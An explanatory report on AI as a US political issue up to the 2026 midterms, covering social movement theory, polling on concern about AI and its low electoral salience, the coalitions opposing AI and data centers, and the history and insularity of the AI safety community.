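# Public concern about AI as a political force, and the place of AI safety advocates in it

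## What a political movement is, and who is worried about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a matter of organized political conflict in the United States within about four years of OpenAI releasing its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Farmers, musicians, pastors, nurses and parents now campaign against particular uses of AI, or against data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run it. A smaller and older community of AI safety advocates campaigns mainly to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including humans losing control of it. Many of them fear that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, but very few say it is the issue that decides their vote. Research on earlier social movements helps explain how such worry turns into law, and why it often does not.

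### Movements, interest groups and parties

A social movement is sustained, organized collective action by people outside the usual channels of power who seek or resist change. *The Concept of Social Movement*, by the sociologist Mario Diani, compares rival definitions and identifies three elements: an informal network linking many people and groups, a conflict over politics or culture, and a common identity. Public opinion lacks the network, since two people who give a pollster the same answer may never meet or do anything about it. Several definitions in the Commons Library's *What is a social movement* also require continuity, which a single protest lacks.

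An interest group is an organization that presses officials on behalf of its members or a cause, often through established ties with a government agency. A party runs candidates for office. For Diani, a movement is a network rather than any single organization within it, so neither an interest group nor a party is a movement, though either may belong to one, as some Green parties have. Diani (2012) later agreed that little separates a movement organization from an interest group that seeks public goods, and that a scholar's choice of label mostly reflects their academic affiliation.

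Allies in a coalition pool their efforts for a limited end and keep their separate identities. Bart Snyder, a Republican farmer in Indiana, fought a data center planned for a site 300 yards from his home. He offered this kind of alliance when he told a New York Times reporter, "If you're against data centers, we'll join forces," in a story the Miami Herald ran as *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*. By Diani's test, American opposition to AI looks more like a loose coalition of several movements, some much older than AI, than like one movement.

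### From concern to law

A worry usually passes through five steps before it changes what anyone is allowed to do, and it can fail at each.

1. **Opinion.** People come to think that something is wrong. They may never agree on what. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, a newsletter article from spring 2026, found plenty of hostility to AI companies and little agreement about the nature of the threat.
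2. **Salience.** The issue comes to weigh with people against prices, health care and everything else. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach*, judged that complaints about AI's affront to human dignity have philosophical merit but "limited political salience".
3. **Organization.** Some of the worried begin to act together and keep at it. Residents who stop a data center may simply go home afterwards.
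4. **Pressure.** Organized people give officials a reason to act, through elections, lobbying, lawsuits or packed public hearings. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to ban data center construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. With Republicans in control of Congress and the White House, the bill had almost no prospect of passing soon.
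5. **Law.** Officials adopt a rule, and the rule survives. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them, although more than 70% of likely voters in a survey that May had wanted state and federal regulators involved.

The order of these steps can vary. AI safety advocates long relied on an inside strategy, seeking influence through experts, officials and companies without mobilizing the public. In effect, they tried to reach the last step without the middle ones.

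### Why worry alone does not organize people

The usual obstacle at the third step is the collective action problem, in which too few people contribute to a shared effort because everyone gains from it whether or not they contribute. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, restated his 1965 argument with the example of farmers who want a tariff on imports. If the tariff passes, every farmer gets a higher crop price, including those who paid no dues to the lobbying organization. One farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether it passes, so a self-interested farmer doesn't pay.

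This logic depends heavily on group size. Suppose a campaign costs *c* and would bring a group a total benefit *B*, spread evenly over *n* members. A member who pays for the whole campaign gains only if *B*/*n* is greater than *c*. If the benefit is $1 million and the cost is $50,000, one of two firms in an industry would pay alone, since its share is $500,000, but one of a million citizens would not, since each citizen's share is $1. Large groups can still organize if they have what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that fall on individuals according to whether they contribute. For example, a union may be able to make membership a condition of employment. The unemployed have nothing comparable, and Olson observed that they are not organized anywhere. If he is right, people who have already lost their jobs to AI will be harder to organize than people who fear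 losing them.

By the same reasoning, the AI companies have an advantage because they are few and have a great deal at stake. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) described technology leaders putting tens of millions of dollars into super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Employee-led groups on the other side had far smaller budgets. But Olson's logic alone does not easily explain why volunteers collect signatures for a pause in AI development, since each volunteer's share of the benefit is tiny. The sociologist Doug McAdam argued in *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement* (1999) that people also act to protect their main sources of meaning and identity, and to keep the approval of those closest to them. The Snyders said the best thing to come out of their campaign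 was the relationships they had built with people of different politics.

Resource mobilization theory emphasizes money, labor and organization over motives. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (1977), McCarthy and Zald were willing to assume that every society has enough discontent to supply a movement, so movements depend on the means to use it. Their example is Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. The American Medical Association claimed that the elderly were not complaining about their care. Older people did need money to pay doctors, but the campaign was organized from outside. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, organized them to support the program after the legislation was already before Congress.

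Opposition to AI has drawn on outside resources too. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar have funded some of the established groups that newcomers find when they look for help, according to the Miami Herald. Yoder (2026) reported in *Climate activists take on a new foe* that climate organizations have turned to data center fights as their own cause stalled. On McCarthy and Zald's account, outside money is ordinary, and it does not make the grievance any less real, though companies sometimes present the backlash as the product of a few alarmists.

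An organized movement also needs political opportunity, meaning conditions outside the movement, such as divided elites or open institutions, that raise its chance of success. McAdam made the idea central to a 1982 book on the Black civil rights struggle. President Franklin Roosevelt was politically secure but did little on civil rights. His successor, Harry Truman, was vulnerable and risked losing the white South, yet in 1948 he ordered the gradual desegregation of the armed forces. McAdam attributes the change to the Cold War. The Soviet Union was using American racism as propaganda, so American diplomats pleaded for reform. Movement leaders had not created this pressure, but it gave them an opportunity to win reforms.

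McAdam later criticized how scholars had come to use the theory. He said they had neglected threats, which can also move people to act, especially in democracies. He also said they had written as though a political opening produces action by itself, when people must first recognize it as an opening. The criticism fits AI well, because many of the newer campaigners saw a threat to a home, a job or a child but no political opening.

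Framing theory is about how people come to see their situation in that way. A frame is a campaign's account of a problem, its cause and its remedy. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) divides framing into diagnosis (what is wrong and who is to blame), prognosis (what to do about it) and motivation (why to join in). The American nuclear disarmament groups of the 1980s agreed on the danger but quarreled bitterly over the diagnosis. Some blamed the defense industry, while others blamed capitalism, runaway technology, moral decline, the Soviet Union or the United States. The quarrel had practical consequences because a diagnosis limits which remedies seem reasonable, so a group that blames the defense industry will not campaign for the same things as one that blames the Soviet Union.

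### The groups and what each wants

AI safety advocates mostly want to slow or halt development of the most powerful AI systems, or to regulate them strictly. Their public turnout is small. "Stop the AI Race", a protest in San Francisco on March 21, 2026, drew about 200 people and was the largest AI safety protest in US history at the time; earlier ones had drawn closer to 25. The organizers asked for a conditional pause, in which each company would stop if the others did. PauseAI, a nonprofit that seeks a halt to AI development, had about 30 active local groups by spring 2026, up from five in 2025. Its group in Boise, Idaho, had ten volunteers.

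Workers and unions want control over how employers use AI, and have sought it mainly through contracts. After the Hollywood strikes of 2023, actors won control over digital replicas of themselves, and writers won a ban on studios replacing them with AI. About 15,000 New York nurses struck in early 2026, partly over AI, and the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) recorded that they won AI safeguards in their contracts for the first time. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) found across its cases that unions often act before any harm has occurred, to defend professional standards. But labor has no single demand of government, and its members' interests diverge. Construction unions build data centers, which white-collar workers increasingly oppose, as Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) reported.

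Parents and child-safety groups want limits on what chatbots may say to minors, and they want legal liability when a chatbot harms a child. Their cause wins support from both parties more easily than most. For example, the attorneys general of 44 states endorsed a 2024 bill for a commission on AI and child exploitation. Families have also sued, and Google and the chatbot company Character.AI settled a lawsuit over a child's suicide.

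Artists want companies to disclose which works they use to train AI, let artists refuse, and pay them. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) traced the organizing behind these demands, including a British coalition of more than 40 creative-industry bodies that has campaigned since December 2024. In early 2026, the British government backed away from a plan to make it easier for AI companies to use copyrighted work. *Dream machine* (2026) concludes that artists gained ground by allying with neighboring groups as well as protesting. But the music business is not united on AI. In May 2026, the head of Warner Music Group complained that resistance to AI was holding the industry back.

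Residents near proposed data centers usually want to keep them out. They worry about water, electricity bills, noise and the character of the area, and many have no position on AI itself. Some have grown more ambitious, and *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) reports the passage of a statewide moratorium in New York by June 2026.

Religious and populist critics object to AI's effects on families and to who profits from it. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, took up the subject after hearing that an AI companion had nearly destroyed a friend's marriage. He asks for "common-sense regulation". Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader, chairs Humans First, a conservative group that began as an offshoot of the Center for AI Safety, an AI safety organization. Steve Bannon, the right-wing populist, complains that the industry lacks transparency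 and accountability. Senator Sanders, on the left, joins union leaders in attacking "AI oligarchs".

These people do not always mean the same thing by "AI". *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that this vagueness feeds a moral panic, and that AI companies encourage the panic because it diverts attention from present harms. The criticism has some force against sweeping talk of AI as a single thing, but much less against a farmer worried about a pond or a nurse bargaining over a contract, because their complaints are specific.

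People worried about AI also disagree about what the problem is. Some safety advocates think, with reason, that campaigners exaggerate data centers' water use, while some on the labor left regard talk of extinction as industry hype. The most serious attempt at a shared account of the problem is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, which describes the threat as a "race to replace" humans. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported that its 34 principles had won support from Bannon, progressives, unions and faith groups. Signing a declaration takes little commitment, and none of the signers had to give up a separate agenda.

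### What "fringe" can mean

Critics in Silicon Valley dismiss opponents of AI as "doomers", which conflates three different ways a group can be fringe. It may have few members, use tactics that most people reject, or hold views far from majority opinion. "Mainstream" can likewise describe a group's size, tactics or views.

A group can be fringe in one sense but not in others. The San Francisco protesters were few, but they demonstrated peacefully, and almost half of Americans share their wish for AI to slow down. The person who threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home used a fringe tactic, however popular the grievance behind it. The Pro-Human declaration applies the word to people on the other side, an "influential fringe" that favors altering or replacing humanity. Their views are far from majority opinion, but they have some power.

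People's views on AI should be further divided into what they demand and why they demand it. More than eight in ten voters backed human oversight of AI in a poll that the Future of Life Institute published to promote its declaration. The institute had an interest in the result, and it is easy to agree with a broad principle. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures support for a demand, and a voter can want oversight without believing that AI might kill everyone.

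### Timeline

- **2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **2023:** Hollywood writers and actors strike, partly over AI.
- **2024:** California's governor vetoes SB 1047.
- **September 2025:** Hundreds of people pack a hearing on a data center in Howell Township, Michigan. Two activists hold a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office.
- **December 2025:** President Trump signs the order against state AI laws.
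- **March 2026:** The Future of Life Institute's coalition announces its declaration. About 200 people join the San Francisco protest. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose a national halt to data center construction.
- **June 2026:** New York's data center moratorium passes.
- **November 2026:** Americans vote in the midterm elections.

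## How widely people worry about AI, and how much it affects their votes

Polls can measure a voter's position on an issue (the side they take), its salience (how much it matters to them compared with other issues), and the intensity of their view (how strongly they hold it). A voter who says humans should oversee AI, for example, is stating a position. Salience and intensity often differ. Someone may hate changing the clocks twice a year but never think of it when choosing a senator, while someone else may call abortion the most important issue in an election and still feel torn about what the law should be. On AI, pollsters have collected a great deal of data about positions and a fair amount about salience, but they have seldom asked how strongly people feel.

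### What Americans tell pollsters

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted between February 17 and 23. In the survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow, and 16% were not sure.

In late September the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked 2,140 adults a similar question. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

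Two separate panels gave nearly the same answer seven months apart, so the majority is probably real and fairly steady. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three answers, yet the worried share was no larger than in Pew's poll, where many people had said they were unsure, so undecided people may not be privately worried.

But "too quickly" is a mild complaint that even someone who enjoys using a chatbot can make. Pew's respondents were more divided about AI's future effects. Over the next 20 years, 40% expected it to affect society negatively, 16% positively, and 31% equally in both ways. They were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting harm and 23% expecting benefit. The figures for negative effects combine "very" and "somewhat" negative answers, so they don't separate slight misgivings from serious worry.

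*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report, found that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted it to protect workers. But respondents didn't have to choose between goals, and most also gave high ratings to economic growth and to limiting environmental harm. A question that includes a trade-off is more informative. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, cited a September poll in which 60% wanted to slow AI development for safety "even if that means China gets ahead of us".

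The same article cited a poll that Politico published on September 16. In that poll, 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and 17% of both Trump and Harris voters called this "almost certain to happen".

The 17% is hard to take literally. People who were nearly sure that AI would kill everyone would presumably call it the country's biggest problem, and far fewer than 17% do. Respondents were rating a catastrophe that had been described to them, and it is much easier to agree with a concern than to raise it unprompted. A cautious reading is that most Americans no longer find the idea outlandish.

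Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, gave the Associated Press an answer that may be typical. He mentioned the film *Terminator* and said people relate to it, but his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He said he could do nothing to control it. Someone in his position can be very worried about AI and still see no reason to base his vote on it. McAdam's point about political opportunity also applies here, since people have to believe an opening exists before they will use it.

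### The trend since 2021, and other countries

Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned. The share was 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and 52% in August 2023. It then stayed almost level, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

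Most of the rise came in a single period of about eight months, and it has not reversed as more people have started using AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though the wording of the question changed slightly. Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic age group, even though younger people use the technology more. Among them, 48% expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 or over. These figures give little support to the industry's hope that people will stop worrying once they have tried the product.

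In 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Confidence fell sharply among Democrats, but the total changed little because it rose by a smaller amount among Republicans.

Americans worry about AI more than people in most other countries. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) compared answers to the question about concern and excitement across 25 countries. The United States and Italy had the highest share of people who were more concerned than excited, at 50% each. The median was 34%. In South Korea, a technologically advanced country, the share was 16%, which suggests that heavy exposure to new technology doesn't produce alarm by itself.

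### How few voters put AI first

Far fewer people name AI as their top issue than say they worry about it. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected several polls in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. In a New York Times/Siena poll, voters named, in their own words, the issue that mattered most in deciding their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers, which put the subject joint 19th. The economy came first with 22%. In a separate Times/Siena poll of battleground states, AI did slightly better but stayed below 1%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% picked AI as the most important problem facing the country.

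After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their votes. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said at a Newsweek event that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). He gave this figure in conversation, without the sample or the exact question, so it deserves less weight than a published poll, though it agrees with the other polls. Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Evidently, the same people could want action against AI companies and still have voted on other issues.

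Hashim and colleagues stress that AI nevertheless ranked above crime, gun policy and racism in the battleground poll, and above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. These rankings are weak evidence that AI matters more to voters than those issues, because only a few respondents separate issues so far down the list. In a sample of 1,200, for example, 3% is 36 people and 2% is 24, and chance could easily account for the gap. Their stronger point is that AI's influence on votes is growing, since it decided almost nobody's vote in the previous election.

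### Why the form of the question matters

Poll results sometimes differ enormously depending on whether the pollster asks an open question, which respondents answer in their own words, or offers a closed list. In *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), the sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked an open question about the country's most important problem. Only 2.4% of people named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. When Schuman and Scott offered other respondents a list of those four problems and told them they could name a different one if they preferred, 60% chose one of the four.

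People take a list as a guide to what kind of answer the pollster wants, while an open question favors whatever has been in the news or on the respondent's mind. A researcher who leaves AI off a list will find little concern about it. In Ipsos (2026), an August poll of 1,215 adults for Reuters, the published answers to the "most important problem" question had no separate line for AI. Anyone who gave that answer was presumably among the 7% counted as "other", so October's 3% does not show a jump from zero.

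The categories can also count concern about AI as concern about other issues. Ipsos's largest category, which 22% chose, was "Economy, unemployment, and jobs". A truck driver who expects a self-driving truck to replace him might well choose it.

The share of people who cite the economy can vary widely with the wording of the question. In the Times/Siena open question, 22% named it. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 midterm voters chose it as the most important issue facing the country. In another Pew survey, Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 84% of registered voters called it very important to their vote, but they rated each issue separately and could call several very important. A campaigner who compares the 80% who support human control of AI with the 22% who named the economy is comparing answers to two quite different questions.

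The political scientist Christopher Wlezien argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005) that "most important problem" questions mix up how important an issue is to people with how much of a problem it currently is. Air safety is important to nearly everyone who flies, but few would call it a national problem in a year without crashes. Wlezien showed that mentions of the economy and foreign affairs in American polls rise and fall largely with actual conditions. When the economy improves, people mention it less, although they presumably care about their incomes as much as before.

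This matters for AI because many of the harms people fear lie in the future. A voter may think AI will matter more than anything else in the long run and still answer "inflation" because groceries are expensive now. On Wlezien's account, AI's salience in polls could rise very quickly after mass layoffs or a serious accident, even if people's underlying priorities stayed the same. It could also fall while worry about AI held steady, because each person gives only one answer and fewer would name AI during a war or a recession.

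The Times/Siena question is probably the best of these for predicting votes, because it asked about voting and didn't suggest any answers. It also produced the lowest figure. But it can't show that AI changed anyone's vote. A loyal Democrat who names AI as the top issue may be giving a reason for a choice they had already made.

### When a small group can decide a race

Suppose 3% of voters put AI first and a fifth of them switch to the same party because of it. The 3% comes from the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and the fifth is invented for this example. The switchers would make up 0.6% of voters, but the margin between the two parties would shift by 1.2 points, because each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other.

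In a hypothetical election with 100,000 voters, party A would have beaten party B by 50,500 to 49,500 if AI were not an issue. But 3,000 voters put AI first, and 600 of them switch from A to B, so B wins by 50,100 to 49,900. If A had started with 51,000 votes to B's 49,000, it would still have won by 800. The switchers decide the race only if A's lead would have been under 1.2 percentage points without the switching.

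Smaller groups have proportionally less effect, as the same hypothetical shows with other starting figures:

| Voters who put AI first | Votes that move, per 100,000, if a fifth switch the same way | Shift in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 0.2 points |
| 1% | 200 | 0.4 points |
| 3% | 600 | 1.2 points |

This assumes that everyone who switches does so in the same direction. If *p* is the share of voters who put AI first, *a* is the fraction of them who switch to party B, and *b* is the fraction who switch to party A, the margin moves toward B by 2*p*(*a* − *b*). If 12% of these voters go to B and 8% go to A, a fifth of them have switched, but the margin moves by only 0.24 points. If 10% go each way, the margin doesn't move, even though 600 people in the example have changed their votes because of AI.

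Votes cast over AI could have cancelled out in 2026, because voters disagreed about which party to trust on it. In Labow's figures, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. In *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, Rothschild (2026) reported a small Republican lead in a September Times/Siena poll. Ipsos (2026) found the Democrats ahead by 26% to 19% in an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, but 49% trusted neither party, the highest share for any of the poll's 13 issues. These figures cover the public as a whole, and the few who put AI first may lean more clearly toward one party.

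A one-fifth switching rate is also generous, because people who already support party B can't switch to it. If the AI voters start out evenly divided, two-fifths of those who would otherwise have backed A would have to switch, and most voters are more loyal than that. Someone who stays home instead of switching moves the margin by only half as much.

But the calculation leaves out voters who give AI some weight without ranking it first. If 30% of voters did so, and one in fifty of them switched to the same party, that would also move 0.6% of the electorate. Hashim and colleagues argue that AI affected votes in roughly this way in 2026, by adding to wider worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. This is plausible, but a poll that asks for a single top issue can't confirm it. Researchers would need experiments that vary what a candidate promises on AI and record whether people's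 choices change.

### Issue publics

The people who could swing a race in this way would form an issue public, a minority who care intensely about one issue and act or vote on it. The psychologist Jon Krosnick developed the idea in *Government Policy and Citizen Passion* (1990), which challenged the assumption that voters weigh candidates' positions on every major issue. In the survey evidence he gathered, people who considered an issue personally important had more stable opinions about it, they saw larger differences between the candidates, and their opinions better predicted how they voted. Most Americans belonged to very few issue publics.

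Krosnick traced membership in an issue public to a person's material interests, social identities and values. All three occur among the groups that oppose AI. An illustrator may be losing commissions, a nurse may take up the issue out of loyalty to a union, and a pastor or an AI safety advocate may do so out of conviction. This suggests several small issue publics, which may not see one another as allies. The illustrator may care passionately about copyright but have no opinion on whether to halt the development of more powerful systems.

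Krosnick found that voters committed to an issue normally see a wide gap between the candidates on it. This is a problem for AI campaigners, because many Americans trust neither party on AI, which suggests that few are committed in this way. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, has a firm position on AI and feels fairly strongly about it, but has no obvious way to vote on it. She told the Associated Press that she was frustrated by President Trump's opposition to regulation and deeply worried about children, but she doubted that the Democrats would do better. "You're all just sitting there," she said of politicians in general.

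### Gun control, a popular cause with a weak movement

Gun control is the standard American example of majority support that failed to produce a strong movement. In December 2012, a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. At the time, about nine in ten Americans supported requiring background checks for more gun sales. The following April, a bill to do so got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

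The Senate's rules were partly responsible, but so was a difference in commitment. Pew found in January 2013 that 23% of people who put gun rights first had ever given money to an organization involved in gun policy, compared with 5% of those who put gun control first. Gun rights supporters were also about twice as likely to have contacted a public official about gun policy. A senator who judged public opinion by letters and donations would have had quite a different impression of it from one who read the polls.

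In *Disarmed* (2006), the political scientist Kristin Goss asked why gun control had never acquired a lasting mass movement, even though most Americans wanted stricter laws and repeated shootings gave them reasons to organize. She attributes this mainly to the groups' funding and strategy rather than to public indifference. Gun control groups lacked the steady support from foundations, churches and government agencies that had helped other causes, such as the campaign against smoking. They long presented the issue as crime policy, which gave ordinary people no particular reason to feel personally involved. Their leaders also sought sweeping national laws rather than smaller local victories that might have given volunteers something to do and a reason to continue.

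The Million Mom March of 2000 supports the point about framing. Its organizers brought hundreds of thousands of people to Washington on Mother's Day by presenting guns as a danger to children. They then struggled to sustain their organization, and it merged into an older gun control group the following year.

Parts of this history closely resemble AI politics. AI safety advocates have also tended to seek large national or international measures, while residents opposing data centers have had local targets they could defeat. Many people also experience AI as a general condition of the times, which is hard to organize around. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on Democratic campaigns in 2026, said that voters were not angry about one specific thing but felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control.

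AI campaigners face less public opposition than gun control campaigners did. Millions of gun owners cared about their side of the question, but no comparable public wants AI to move faster. Only 8% of adults in the AP-NORC poll and 2% in Pew's thought it was developing too slowly. The opposition consists mainly of companies and investors, who have a great deal of money but few votes of their own. A weak movement can also grow stronger. After Sandy Hook, new gun control groups built volunteer networks across the country, and in 2022 Congress passed its first major gun safety law in nearly 30 years, although it took another school massacre, in Uvalde, Texas, to bring the bill to a vote.

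### Whether intense voters are enough

Brad Carson, who leads Public First, a network of political committees that back AI safety, has argued that AI's low salience among voters matters less than it seems. Shortly before the midterms, he said politics was a matter of "stitching together intense voters", however few they are. Carson has a clear interest in making this argument, but Hashim and colleagues agree with him. They note that guns and abortion have never been among most voters' top five issues, yet single-issue voters on both can swing elections.

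The gun case partly supports Carson, since a committed minority repeatedly beat a larger and less committed majority. But gun rights supporters also had the National Rifle Association, which told its members how legislators had voted and gave them a shared identity as gun owners. Over time, one party became their reliable ally. A politician who opposed them could predict the consequences. In 2026, voters who put AI first had no comparably established organization, identity or party ally, and a legislator could reasonably wonder what they wanted and whether they would notice a vote against them.

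There is also little evidence yet that they are intense. Naming AI as the top issue takes only a few seconds. In an electorate of 100 million, 0.4% would be 400,000 people, but the San Francisco protest in March drew about 200. Polls modeled on Pew's 2013 gun survey could ask whether people have given money, contacted an official or changed a vote because of AI. That would test Carson's claim far better than asking again whether AI is moving too fast.

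His argument is most convincing for low-turnout elections. Suppose a district has 100,000 registered voters, 1,000 of whom put AI first, and only 20,000 people vote in a party's primary. If all 1,000 took part, they would make up 5% of that electorate. Party loyalty would not stop them from voting based on AI, since every candidate belongs to the same party. They would still have to turn out and agree on a candidate, which would take organization.

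Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes in the general election, outside certain local races and ballot measures. The exception for ballot measures makes sense, because voters who give AI low priority can still act on their opinion when the only question is a data center, whereas in a Senate race they have to weigh AI against every other issue. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 such local contests that day, even though AI was rarely a reason for choosing a candidate.

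## How AI safety advocates became separate from the wider public

Some people considered AI the most important issue long before pollsters asked about it. They met on internet forums, and for most of two decades they tried to persuade researchers, donors and officials rather than voters. This helps explain why AI safety advocates have plenty of money and expertise but few followers.

### From email lists to funded institutes

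The community began in the 1990s among technology enthusiasts who discussed life extension, space settlement and thinking machines on email lists. One of them, the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. At first he wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, but he soon decided that it would probably be disastrous unless someone worked out how to give it the right goals, a problem researchers now call alignment. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known example of the problem, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

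In 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, a forum for people who wanted to reason more accurately. Its regulars, who call themselves rationalists, argued about probability and cognitive bias as well as AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers trace their choice of career to Yudkowsky's writing, which includes a very long Harry Potter fan fiction. Most academics kept their distance. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared their wariness to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

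Effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2010, brought donors to AI safety. Its members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and at first they concentrated on causes such as malaria nets. Some then adopted longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to those who may live in the far future. On this view, even a small reduction in the probability of extinction seems an excellent use of charity, because extinction would prevent billions of future lives. This reasoning led philanthropists with no particular interest in computers to take up AI as a cause.

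Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, entered the field in 2015. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls that few other philanthropists took the risks seriously at the time, and that the early grants mainly supported training programs and new research centers. Open Philanthropy also funded policy work, including $55 million in 2019 for a center on technology and security at Georgetown University. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried became a second large source of money, until his exchange went bankrupt that November. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that these overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

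### How the group grew apart

The separation came from ordinary choices that reinforced one another, beginning with recruitment, though few members set out to form a closed group. In the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, by the research organization Rethink Priorities, 18% of respondents had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, and 16% from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Among highly engaged respondents, 61% said personal contacts had been important in getting them involved, compared with 27% of the less engaged. There was a similar gap for local and university groups. Every movement recruits through friends, but people tend to associate with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. Students at Oxford or Stanford, for example, mostly know other students at those universities.

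Funding for AI safety came from few places. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving spent about $400 million on AI safety in 2025, while the next-largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed $60 million. Coefficient therefore supplied roughly 70% of the money that the bulletin counts, though some grants may appear twice. A funder this dominant can influence what people think without telling them, because applicants can see what it has funded before and someone with an unfamiliar idea has few other places to take it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has blamed grantmakers and the leaders of the AI company Anthropic for a surge of interest in one line of technical research that he considers misguided. In the funders' defense, federal agencies had shown little interest in alignment, so many projects would otherwise have had no money.

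MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, combined funding and recruitment. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the student side project that MATS grew out of. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now admits 4% to 7% of applicants and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. Berger discloses in the letter that his wife works there.

Members also developed a vocabulary, including "x-risk" for existential risk, "timelines" for forecasts of when AI will match human abilities, and "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. This jargon saves colleagues time but excludes everyone else. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study by Ahmed and colleagues to argue that close networks and shared jargon helped the community gain influence, but also made its members more likely to think alike. Even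 "AI safety" acquired a specialized meaning. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) shows that definitions of the field often cover only or mainly catastrophic harms from future systems. A mother who worries about what a chatbot tells her son would call that a safety problem, and might be surprised that many specialists meant something else.

The community had much closer ties to AI companies than to the public. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. The founder and several researchers of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, came from leading AI companies. METR has also hired people from Coefficient and 80,000 Hours. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, describes funders, researchers and company staff around San Francisco who share buildings, friends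 and romantic partners. These ties gave advocates information that outsiders lacked, but also made it awkward for them to campaign against companies that employed their friends.

When people who already agree talk mainly to one another, their views tend to become more extreme, an effect psychologists call group polarization. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested it in 2005 with about 60 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups from the same city discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups generally moved left and the Colorado Springs groups moved right, even in anonymous answers, and members of each group came to disagree less with one another. People in such groups hear more arguments for the side they already favor, want to stay in good standing with the group, and grow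 more confident when others agree.

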